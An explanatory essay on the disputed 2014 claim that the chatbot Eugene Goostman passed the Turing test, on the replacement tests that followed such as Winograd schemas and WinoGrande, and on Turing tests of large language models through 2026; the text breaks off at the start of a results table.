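# Eugene Goostman and the debate over the Turing test as a measure of AI

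## The 2014 claim and why it was disputed

Eugene Goostman is a chatbot, a program that holds typed conversations, and it poses as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began work on it in 2001. It became famous in June 2014, when the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that it had passed the Turing test. In that test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in a 1950 paper, a judge converses by text with hidden witnesses and tries to tell the machine from the person. The University of Reading's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), called the result historic, and newspapers repeated the claim. Most specialists who commented thought it was wrong, though not all for the same reason, and some of their reasons are stronger than others.

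### Turing's game and the 70 per cent sentence

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss, with a question about a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, then must say which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later readers have dropped the distinction between man and woman, so in their version, the three-party test, the judge compares a machine with a human.

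Later in the paper, Turing describes a two-party version of the test. He likens it to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion. In his example, the witness defends a line of a sonnet. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind being compared to it. The witness replies that people who speak of a winter's day mean a typical one.

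Neither version comes with a numerical pass mark. The paper's only source for the 30% mark used in 2014 is a forecast. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes for questions, would have at best a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification". A judge who is right at most 70% of the time is wrong at least 30% of the time. In emails to the science writer Simon Singh, Huma Shah, who coordinated the 2014 contest, quotes Turing's sentence and calls it "where the 30% pass rate interpretation comes from". Singh (2014) published the emails as *University of Reading stands by its appalling Turing Test press release*. The press release gave no hint that the mark was an interpretation and stated that a computer passes if people take it for a human more than 30% of the time.

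A judge who guesses at random in the three-party test is right half the time, so a machine can fulfil Turing's forecast even if judges identify it considerably more often than they would by chance.

### The contest at the Royal Society

Shah ran the contest with Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, on 6 and 7 June 2014. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes the design. There were 30 judges, 30 hidden humans and five programs. In each round, a judge chatted with a human and a machine in side-by-side windows and had five minutes to divide between them. Every judge played five rounds, one with each program, for a total of 150 rounds (30 per program) and 300 conversations. The judges knew that every pair held one human and one machine, and they could ask about anything. The hidden humans were unpaid and were told only to be themselves and keep their identities private.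 This differs slightly from Turing's version, in which the human player tries to help the interrogator.

Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify Eugene as a machine, a score of 33%. The runner-up, Elbot, scored 27%, and the other three programs scored 20%, 13% and 7%. Shah told Singh that Eugene had scored 25% at a contest in Reading in 2008 and 29.17% at Bletchley Park in 2012.

Thirty judges is a small sample. The 95% interval around 10 out of 30 runs from roughly 19% to 51%, so the result cannot show that Eugene had improved on 2012 or even on 2008, let alone that its underlying rate was above 30%. If it had fooled two fewer judges, it would have scored 27%, level with Elbot. With one fewer, it would have scored exactly 30%, and whether it passed would have depended on how the criterion was worded. The transcript paper requires wrong identifications "more than 30% of the time", whereas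 the organisers' other paper of the same year, Warwick and Shah (2015), *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, requires only 30% or more.

### What counted as a fooled judge

On the score sheet, judges could mark each witness as human, machine or unsure. Warwick and Shah gave Eugene a point whenever the judge did not mark it as a machine, regardless of how the judge marked the person in the other window. Their paper prints all ten of Eugene's successful rounds and describes the three others in which a judge misjudged the human, so readers can reconstruct how all 30 judges voted.

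| Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on the hidden human | Judges | Point for Eugene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 2 | Yes |
| Human | Human | 4 | Yes |
| Unsure | Human | 2 | Yes |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 | Yes |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 | Yes |
| Machine | Machine | 2 | No |
| Machine | Unsure | 1 | No |
| Machine | Human | 17 | No |

According to the press release, Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and Shah wrote to Singh that ten judges thought they were talking to a human. Six of those ten did, and the other four were unsure. Only two judges made the mistake at issue in Turing's game, which is to take the machine for the human and the human for the machine. Turing's interrogator has to decide which is which and cannot answer "unsure".

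The 33% is a rate of non-detection, which matters when comparing it with results from other Turing tests. The share of judges who called Eugene human, which is the usual meaning of a pass rate in a two-party test, was 20%. The 2014 test did not measure a win rate, the share of rounds in which a judge forced to choose picks the machine, but the table allows an estimate of its range. Three judges rated Eugene as more human than its rival, and seven gave both witnesses the same mark and could have chosen either. Forced choices consistent with those marks would have given Eugene between 3 and 10 of the 30 rounds. The hidden humans did far better on the same sheets, with 23 of 30 judges marking them as human.

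Warwick and Shah point out that they could have scored the program more generously. If judges had to identify both witnesses correctly, 13 of them failed and the score would be 43%. Warwick and Shah chose to count only the verdicts on the machine, and they call this count strict. However, it is lenient in treating "unsure" as a point for the machine. In one round that same weekend, a technical fault stopped Cleverbot, another of the five programs, from sending any text. The judge typed for five minutes without getting a reply and marked the witness as unsure, which gave Cleverbot a point. Cleverbot's total of 7% amounts to two judges, so half of its score came from the fault. Warwick and Shah report this case themselves and conclude that a machine could in principle pass by remaining silent throughout.

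### How the program worked

Most of Eugene's replies were written in advance. Veselov told the New East Digital Archive, in *Man vs machine* (2014), that while some chatbots learn from their conversations, his came with predetermined answers, some encyclopaedia facts and very simple arithmetic. When it had no answer, it redirected the conversation by asking a question. The program chose its replies by matching patterns in what the other person typed. Veselov told RFE/RL that adding new patterns was risky because they could overlap with the old ones. The team had therefore not updated the program for the contest. During the 2014 crisis in Ukraine, its Ukrainian schoolboy character still named Leonid Kuchma as president, although Kuchma had left office nine years earlier.

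The method descends from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It handed the user's own statements back with the pronouns swapped, and fell back on a stock phrase when no rule applied. The results were convincing enough to give a name to the ELIZA effect, the human tendency to credit simple programs with understanding. (Warwick and Shah use the term more loosely, for any case in which a judge marks a machine as human.)

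ELIZA played a therapist, so it could get away with answering a question by asking another. Eugene's persona, a boy, gave the program a similar excuse. In the University of Reading's release, Veselov explains that the boy can claim to know anything, but "his age also makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". The boy also spoke English as a second language, which excused odd sentences. The program filled some of the gaps with jokes and talk of a guinea pig.

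In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson questioned a publicly available version of the program. He asked which is bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. The program replied that it couldn't make a choice right now and would think it out later, then added, "And I forgot to ask you where you are from". When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Two questions later, he asked how many legs an ant has, and it gave the same answer.

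Eugene asked where the judge was from, in one wording or another, in all ten rounds that it won at the Royal Society, and in seven of them it also asked about the judge's job. Warwick and Shah regard these stock questions as one of its main tactics, since a judge who answers them has less time to ask anything. Judge 2 opened by asking what Eugene had eaten for breakfast. It answered, "I'm not going to answer such a provocative question!" and asked her occupation. By the end she had told it that she was an actress and writer from Dorset, and it had said that it came from Odesa. She marked Eugene as human and the woman in the other window, who had given rather flat answers about her school exams, as a machine.

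None of the ten judges asked Eugene a question like Aaronson's. Two of them asked something similar, but in the other chat window, not Eugene's. Judge 21 asked how many left hands the witness had, and the witness, a human, joked, "The same as right hands". The judge concluded that the witness was a machine and gave it 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation.

### Objections and replies

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, had a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. People wrote to congratulate him on the news, but in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) did not accept that he had won. Warwick had stressed that the conversations were unrestricted, but Kurzweil argued that a witness claiming to be a child with poor English in effect restricted them. When he chatted with the program,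 it could not say how many marbles were in a bowl after two were added to two, and it kept asking where he lived after he had told it.

Veselov told the New East Digital Archive that adults don't know everything either, and that many people, himself included, speak English as a second language. Turing's paper supports him more than the critics allowed, because it permits deceit and evasion. Turing expects the machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator, and in his first sample exchange the witness declines to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. The published rounds also suggest that the boy's age mattered less than people supposed. Eugene stated it in only one of the ten conversations, and of the six judges who called it human, only two took it for a teenager (one of those thought it was a girl). Another took it for an adult native speaker. The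 foreign English seems to have mattered more, since four of the six marked Eugene as a non-native speaker.

Eugene's persona broke no rule, but it lowered the standard of answer that a judge would accept, with no obvious limit to how far it could fall. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once mocked a program that posed as a psychiatric patient by proposing a simpler one, an electric typewriter that sits and hums, as a model of an autistic child who does not speak. Turing wanted answers as "satisfactory and sustained" as those in his sonnet examination, and it is hard to find three consecutive replies by Eugene that meet that description.

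Critics also complained that the conversations were too short and the judges too naive. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who served as a judge, estimated that the five minutes, split between two witnesses on a slow system, allowed four or five exchanges with each. The published transcripts support his estimate. Eugene gave between four and nine replies, just under six on average, and the humans gave between two and six, just under four on average. Warwick and Shah answer that five minutes is the only duration Turing mentioned, though they concede that he may have meant five for each witness. They add that he asked for average interrogators. One of the judges who called Eugene human was in any case an expert on robotics. An Oxford philosopher and his students claimed in print that they had easily spotted the machines in nine rounds of the 2008 contest, but the organisers' records showed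 that they had got four of the nine wrong.

All of that is fair as a reading of Turing's forecast, but it doesn't make six replies from a chatbot any more informative. Warwick and Shah themselves say that a 20-minute test would have been extremely hard for any machine at the time. They also object that people who chat with Eugene online already know it is a bot. This objection is partly valid against Aaronson and Kurzweil, because their transcripts don't show how a judge who didn't know would have voted. But Eugene's shoebox reply would have been just as bad if Aaronson hadn't known he was talking to a bot.

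The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected to counting votes at all. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, he argued that a machine passes only if it has the full verbal capacity of a human being and nobody can tell it from a person, for a lifetime if necessary. He dismissed fooling some people for five minutes as a party game. His title alludes to Turing's remark that a Gallup poll would be absurd, but Turing was referring to a poll on what the words "machine" and "think" mean. A few pages later, Turing imagines using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they are right. He sets this idea aside only because he is more interested in imaginable computers than in those available at the time. Harnad's lifelong standard may well be better science, but it is his own, and counting judges' votes does not contradict Turing's paper.

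The dispute was also about what a pass would prove. Murray Shanahan, in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, said that of course the test had not been passed, since human-level AI was still a very long way off. Warwick and Shah attack this argument hardest. They write that the test was never a test of human-level intelligence, and that a pass shows only that a machine can keep up a conversation of its own sort for a short while. Aaron Sloman, an AI researcher who had been one of the judges, likewise told IBTimes UK that Turing set up the game as a framework for refuting arguments against thinking machines, and never said that success in it would prove intelligence.

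The philosopher Alva Noë made a similar argument in *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014), a National Public Radio commentary of 13 June on WNYC's site. He found the denunciations "a bit odd" and compared them to the feeling that a soccer team that wins on penalties didn't really win. He thought Turing's aim was to replace a meaningless question with one that a game can decide, and that the game had been decided. He happily granted that "a mindless bag of tricks" could pass the test, and found this instructive.

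Shanahan's inference fails against this defence, because showing that a machine isn't intelligent doesn't show that it lost the game. But the defence weakens the press release's claim of a milestone in artificial intelligence. Eighteen months after the release, its two scientific authorities were explaining that an unplugged computer might pass the test. Veselov had been more modest from the start, telling RFE/RL that Eugene was closer to entertainment technology than to a historic step for the field. Some critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, also concluded that AI needed a different test.

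The organisers' defence is weakest on the pass mark. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who has written a book on the test, argued that Turing's forecast is not the test itself. In his reading, a machine passes when judges can do no better than chance at identifying it in an open-ended conversation. The forecast describes something much easier, which ELIZA had arguably managed decades earlier. Shanahan agreed that 30% was an expectation for the year 2000, and added that Eugene was not the first to meet such a standard, because PARRY, a 1972 program that posed as a patient with schizophrenia, had fooled 48% of psychiatrists.

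Warwick and Shah admit that the sentence reads "more in the sense of a prediction", but reply that it is the only place where Turing gives any parameters. Their one better piece of evidence is his 1952 statement that a machine passes if it takes in a considerable portion of a jury of non-experts. This is a condition for passing, and it seems less demanding than Shieber's. But it includes no figure, and a judge who ticks "unsure" has not been taken in. By that measure, Eugene took in six of 30 jurors. The criterion in the 1950 paper is even less favourable to Eugene, because it requires judges to be wrong about the machine as often as they are about a human player in the same seat. Nobody at the Royal Society ran the rounds needed to test this, with a human pretender in place of the program. The closest comparison in the records is between the 23 "human" verdicts for the human witnesses and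 the six for Eugene.

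## Tests proposed as replacements, and what became of them

The critics who wanted a different test cared less about whether Eugene had passed than about how close such a program could come. They argued that if it could score 33% by using tricks, the test itself was at fault.

Gary Marcus made this case in The New Yorker on 9 June 2014, two days after the contest. He wrote that Eugene's victory showed only "the ease with which we can fool others", a line he reprinted in 2025 in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. In a radio interview that week, NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence*, he agreed with the presenter that the test was "kind of a gullibility test". Yet in *Am I Human?*, an article for Scientific American, Marcus (2017) wrote that the judges had only a few minutes and would soon have detected the deception if they had had longer. That is a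 much better argument for lengthening the Turing test than for abolishing it.

The argument made by Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, relied less on Eugene. He accepted Turing's general approach of calling a machine intelligent if it acts intelligently, but he thought the imitation game was an arbitrary choice. He wrote that Mr Spock of Star Trek would fail it badly and that the eccentric Turing might have failed it too. Turing had conceded in 1950 that a thinking machine might play the game badly, but he was interested in machines that play it well. Vardi wanted a set of tests for different aspects of intelligence, some of which, such as chess, machines had already passed.

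Marcus, Rossi and Veloso reached the same conclusion in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2016), their editorial for a special issue of AI Magazine. They called the test "highly gameable" and gave Eugene as their example, misdating its win to 2015.

### How a Winograd schema works

The best-known replacement, the Winograd Schema Challenge, predates the dispute. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, presented it in 2011, and he, Davis and Morgenstern gave a fuller account in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* in 2012. They had in mind the Loebner competition, a regular Turing test contest in which judges had five minutes and the winning programs relied on a "dust cloud" of mostly canned small talk and jokes. That description also fits Eugene's performance two years later quite well.

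A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences, identical except for a word or two, with a pronoun that refers to a different thing in each. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972. In one version of his sentence, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated it.

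A test consists of one sentence from each of many pairs, chosen at random. People should get nearly all of them right, and guessing gives 50%. The program cannot ask the judge where she is from, and a persona does not help it. The later contest counted an omitted answer as wrong, whereas at the Royal Society a program that sent no text had earned a point.

The one-word switch guards against subtler tricks. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right about the small suitcase and wrong about the big trophy, so it will score about 50% over many questions. The same is true of any rule that ignores the switched word.

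Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude clues in the switched word itself. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant and a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. They rejected another about a racecar and a school bus because "racecar" and "fast" so often occur together. A good schema had to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would solve it. In Winograd's own example, they thought it "wildly implausible" that a program could use the statistics of "feared" and "advocated" to decide when to change its answer, so it would need some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

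Levesque and colleagues were more guarded about what a pass would mean. Like Turing, they preferred to say only that the program would be showing behaviour we would call thinking in a person. They expected success to come from programs that reason with explicitly stated knowledge, but they would accept statistical methods if those worked better.

### Eugene's part in the prize contest

*Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?* (Marcus, 2013) recommended the schemas to readers of The New Yorker ten months before Eugene's win, so Eugene did not cause the challenge, but it did help to publicise it. On 28 July 2014, seven weeks after the Royal Society contest, the speech-recognition company Nuance announced a $25,000 prize for a program that could match people on the schemas. The press release refers to Eugene in one sentence, not by name but as the "recently unveiled program modeling a 13-year-old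 boy". It says that the program left many sceptical and that such efforts suggest the Turing test may not be ideal.

Planning for the Winograd Schema Challenge probably began before Eugene's result. Charles Ortiz of Nuance said in a 2016 interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that it had started about three years earlier. The organisers write on their website, Commonsense Reasoning, that the challenge "received further attention" after Eugene's result, which seems accurate.

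The Winograd Schema Challenge ran only once, at an AI conference in 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four entrants submitted six programs. Schemas are hard to write, so the first round used 60 problems with ambiguous pronouns but no twin sentence, mostly taken from existing texts. In one of them, a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". A program needed 90% to reach the second round, which would have used real schemas. That threshold was about the human level. In a trial of candidate material, described in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (2016), the same researchers found that 21 people gave the intended answer 91% of the time.

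The best score on the day was 48%, or 29 out of 60. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected a handful of questions, and with corrected files two programs from the University of Science and Technology of China reached 58%. Random guessing on 60 two-way choices would score at least 58% about one time in eight. Some problems, like the donkey's, had three candidates, which slightly lowers the score expected from guessing. No program qualified for the second round, so none was tested on Winograd schemas in the first Winograd Schema Challenge.

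### Language models reach human scores

Within three years, programs were scoring 90% on the real schemas using the statistics of text. One simple method, which Trinh and Le introduced in 2018, replaces "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and uses a language model to calculate which version makes the remaining words, "is too big", more probable. Nobody has to tell the program anything about size or containers. The test's designers had checked their sentences against Google's counts of matching pages, which take no account of context, whereas a language model uses the whole sentence.

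*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects all the scores in the table except GPT-4's, which comes from *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are language models that researchers trained further on similar problems before testing them.

| System | Year | Original set (273 sentences) | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
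| Rules and web searches | 2018 | 57.1% | – |
| Trinh and Le's language models | 2018 | 63.7% | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% | – |
| BERT, trained further | 2019 | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa, trained further | 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5, trained further | 2021 | – | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | – | 87.5% |
| People | | 92.1% (on 143 schemas) | 94% |

The last column refers to a larger set, *WinoGrande* (2019), which Sakaguchi and colleagues built because programs were close to human scores on the original but, in their view, had not acquired common sense. They paid crowd workers to write roughly 44,000 sentences. To remove those with statistical giveaways, they trained many simple classifiers on a language model's numerical representations of the sentences and discarded any sentence that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, leaving 12,282.

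The filter weakened the test by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the surviving sentences had no twin, and so lacked the protection that the one-word switch gave. Other sentences were badly written. In one, the tables are described as round and the tablecloths as square, and the question is which of them were square. WinoGrande remained difficult for AI systems for about two years.

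### Why the scores did not settle the question

Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, who had developed and promoted the Winograd Schema Challenge, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The paper concludes that the challenge was natural for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. Its main explanation is that the designers had confused a task with a method. People seem to use everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, so the designers assumed that a machine would have to do so as well.

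Several people had predicted this outcome before machines passed the test, which makes the later judgment that it was inadequate look less convenient. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, the paper's first author, was a graduate student when he built the BERT system in the table.

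The paper also cites evidence that does not depend on hindsight. Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and leakage from the training text, and scores fell considerably when they corrected for these. The leftover clues can't explain much of the progress by themselves. Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations would solve 37 of the 273 original sentences, such as one that asks whether a fallen tree or a damaged roof has to be "repaired". A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, well below 90%.

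Leakage is a more serious possibility for the original set. Gevers and colleagues report that RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains 58% of it. WinoGrande has leaked much less, and they found that memorisation had very little effect on scores there. Rewording had a larger effect. When they paraphrased the WinoGrande sentences to put the answer at the end, every model they tested did worse, and the largest version of Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which they had to change along with the wording. They measured the probability of the words after the answer on the original sentences, and the probability of the answer itself on the paraphrases.

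Kocijan and colleagues concede that the findings of Elazar's team apply to systems given extra training on the task, not to later systems that succeeded without it, such as GPT-3. They argued more broadly that language models still gave nonsensical answers too often to be credited with common sense. That was a reasonable view of the systems of 2022, but it need not hold for later ones.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim on newer systems, using a method much like the one-word switch. It starts from a question that had spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away and I want to wash my car, should I walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. But a model that answers "drive" may just recommend driving whatever the purpose of the trip. Checking this requires changing a fact, for instance by saying the trip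 is to buy a gift card, and seeing whether the answer changes too.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this kind, on many everyday subjects, and measured

*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R),

where *p*(A) is how often a model chooses the more demanding option when the hidden constraint applies, and *p*(R) is how often it does so after a small edit has removed the constraint. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the constraint scores 0. Human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat flattering because the same ratings had decided which pairs to keep. Of ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, Claude Opus 4.6 0.82, GPT-5.4 0.61 and Llama 4 Scout 0.41. Claude made no mistakes when the constraint applied, but in 18% of trials it still chose the demanding option when there was no reason to. An ordinary accuracy score on the first half of each pair would have put it at the top.

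The best model of early 2026 therefore matched people on this test, while most of the others still scored below them. The pairs concern practical choices, not pronouns, so they do not make the Winograd scores more credible. But they show that Levesque's switch was a sound idea, and that it works best when a model is tested on both versions. A program that gets 90% of single sentences right may get both sentences right in as few as 80% of pairs.

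Researchers still use WinoGrande, but the latest check casts doubt on its value as a measure of common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 openly available models on WinoGrande and three similar sets, then on eight tasks that should need the same everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or indirect requests. After allowing for a model's size and general ability, the common-sense scores consistently helped to predict performance on only a few of the eight tasks, most clearly one about false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. Repaired versions of the benchmarks predicted no better. The models were small to medium-sized and some were old, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

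### Broader tests, and one that nobody has built

Eugene's influence is easier to document for Marcus's own proposal. He ended his June 2014 New Yorker essay by calling for a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White, the main character of *Breaking Bad*, considered having an associate killed. Marcus recounts that Francesca Rossi, then president of the organisation that runs the IJCAI conferences, read the essay and offered to help create the test. They recruited the roboticist Manuela Veloso, and in January 2015 about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas. The researchers settled on a competition with several events, and the meeting led to the special issue of AI Magazine.

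Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence proposed giving machines ordinary school exams. Their program Aristo was already averaging 75% on multiple-choice fourth-grade science questions without diagrams. Exams are cheap and leave little room for evasion, but they share a weakness with the Winograd schemas, because a machine may reach the answers in a different way from the pupils the exams were written for.

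Ortiz proposed a test that would be much harder to pass by a shortcut, but it is slow and awkward to run. A robot would have to assemble a structure from a pile of parts, following written and illustrated instructions, and then explain what it had done. By contrast, a team at IBM proposed the I-athlon, a set of varied tasks that computers would mark without human judges.

Kocijan and colleagues describe this as a tension between tests that are easy to mark and tests that are definitive. After the defeat of their schemas, they favoured the second kind, suggesting free-form questions about a long document or an interactive examination of how deeply a system understands something. The latter is close to the oral examination on a sonnet in Turing's paper, except that the machine doesn't pretend to be human. Levesque and colleagues had admitted in 2012 that their test was less demanding than that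 conversation, but they chose it because it was harder to abuse.

Marcus's comprehension challenge is also one of the demanding tests. Eugene's tactics would fail because someone who has seen the episode can mark an evasive answer as wrong, and a new episode is not yet in any system's training data. But in 2025 Marcus wrote that nobody had ever fully implemented the challenge. Writing the questions and marking the answers would take a lot of work, and the questions would need constant replacement because reviews and analyses of a popular programme appear within hours of its broadcast. Marcus put the cost at $25 million to $50 million, beyond most academic budgets. He was willing to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance, but nobody can settle the bet without the test.

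Kramer, Baur and Reinhardt (2026) have since proposed a similar test, "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", in *The Tatort Test of Intelligence*. An AI would watch a 90-minute episode of the German crime series *Tatort* and explain every relevant detail, including what the characters believe and want, and who committed the crime. The last question has a short answer that anyone can check. But with only a handful of suspects, a machine could sometimes guess the murderer, so a human examiner would still have to mark the explanation.

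## Turing tests of large language models, 2023 to 2026

While some researchers looked for replacements for the Turing test, others returned to it because of large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. By 2023 many people speculated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, would pass, and some wrote that it already had, but hardly anyone had run a careful test.

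### Two-party tests

In 2023, Daniel Jannai and colleagues ran one early test, an online game called Human or Not. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that players correctly identified people 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time, which gives the bots a pass rate of about 40%.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, thought the game's design made the 40% figure hard to interpret. Players had 20 seconds for each message, which was too little time for a difficult question. Each player was both judge and witness, so people spent part of their two minutes trying to prove they were human. The game also had no weak program for comparison, so the figure could have reflected either good bots or inattentive players.

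Jones and Bergen ran their own test on a public website, with separate roles for judge and witness. A judge had up to five minutes with one witness, which was a person, ELIZA, or one of 45 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The versions differed mainly in their prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to behave. After exclusions, 4,730 verdicts remained. Judges decided that the best version of GPT-4 was human in 49.7% of its 855 games, compared with 66% for human witnesses and 22% for ELIZA. ELIZA scored higher than the worst GPT-4 version, at 6%, and every version of GPT-3.5, none of which exceeded 20%.

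Jones and Bergen called the outcome ambiguous. They had recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and some of the human witnesses pretended to be bots for fun. The software also sent more judges to the versions that were doing well, and the researchers kept improving the set-up during the study.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, avoided most of these problems. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 500 people through the online research platform Prolific and assigned them at random to five groups. One group served as human witnesses. The other four, about 100 people each, questioned a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA for five minutes, and each judge gave one verdict. The pass rates were 67% for humans, 54% for GPT-4, 50% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for ELIZA.

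ELIZA and the humans scored almost exactly what they had a year earlier, but GPT-3.5 scored much higher. It had previously passed in only 14% of games with the prompt that Jones and Bergen adapted for the new study, though there were just 28 of them. The model was a newer release and the prompt had changed slightly, but neither change obviously explains such a large increase. Jones and Bergen had noticed in 2023 that small edits to a prompt had unexpected effects, so a single score is weak evidence of what a model can do with different instructions.

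### Which mark counts as a pass

In both studies, GPT-4 easily passed the 30% mark used in 2014. Jones and Bergen consider that mark arbitrary, since it isn't clear that Turing meant his forecast to define success. They prefer 50%, the point at which judges recognise the machine no better than chance. GPT-4 met that mark with 54% (95% interval, 44% to 63%).

A third possibility is to require the machine to pass as often as people do, which was 66% or 67% of the time in these studies. GPT-4 fell short in both. Jones and Bergen worry that this standard may be unfair, because the machine has to deceive while the human only has to be honest.

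It may be a hard mark, but it is the one that matches the title of the 2024 paper. Suppose that half the witnesses are human and half are machines. The judges' overall accuracy is then

½ × (*p*(H) + 1 − *p*(M)),

where *p*(H) is the pass rate of the humans and *p*(M) that of the machine. This comes to 50% only when the two pass rates are equal. With 67% and 54% it is 56.5%, and the gap between the two rates was statistically significant. As a group, then, people could distinguish GPT-4 from a human, though not by much.

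A three-party test with a forced choice avoids this difficulty. Every round the machine wins is one the human loses, so a machine that wins 50% of rounds has done exactly as well as the people it played against.

### ELIZA as a check on the judges

Careless judging helps a weak machine reach 50%. If every judge tossed a coin, every witness would score about 50%, even one that sent no text, as happened with Cleverbot in one round in 2014. A score near 50% can also come from a sample too small to reveal a difference.

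To check for guessing, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA among the witnesses. A model passes only if its score is not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's score from the same pool of judges is significantly below 50%. ELIZA's 22% in 2024 was low enough to rule out guessing by all the judges, and limits how many could have been guessing. If some judges guessed at random and the rest always recognised ELIZA, the guessers made up 44% of the group. The true share was probably smaller, because some judges had reasons for thinking ELIZA was human. In the 2023 study, a few thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model.

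The check shows only that the judges could spot a very poor program. They might still have missed a subtle difference between a good one and a person. Jones and Bergen concede that a critic could always ask for a stronger baseline. A score well above 50% is more convincing, because guessing pulls every score towards 50% but not past it.

### Three-party tests

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, argue that the three-party format should be harder for a machine because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. They cite two earlier studies using this format, one by Restrepo Echavarría on ChatGPT-4 and one by a group in New Zealand and the United States, in which judges detected older models more than 90% of the time.

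In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the 1950 paper as literally as possible. They brought people from the University of Canterbury into a laboratory, seated each judge between two laptops and set no time limit. They also ran the comparison rounds that the Royal Society contest had lacked, in which a man pretending to be a woman took the machine's place. Judges were wrong about the man in 21 of 37 games, and about GPT-4-Turbo in one of 37.

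GPT-4-Turbo, as Temtsin and colleagues set it up, clearly failed the test. They used one prompt, which told the model to write formally, use no more than two sentences, and seldom ask a question. They attribute the better results in other studies to the five-minute limit, noting that their own judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine. But they found no relation between the length of a game and the accuracy of the verdict. The judges made only one mistake about the computer, so a relation would have been hard to detect in those games.

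Jones and Bergen obtained a very different result with newer models and a persona, an invented character for the model to play. The five-minute results first appeared in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and PNAS published the full study on 19 May 2026. In 1,023 rounds, 126 psychology students and 158 Prolific workers took turns as judge and witness. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played some rounds with the persona and others with a minimal prompt that told them to convince the judge they were human.

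| Witness | Win rate | Students | Prolific workers |
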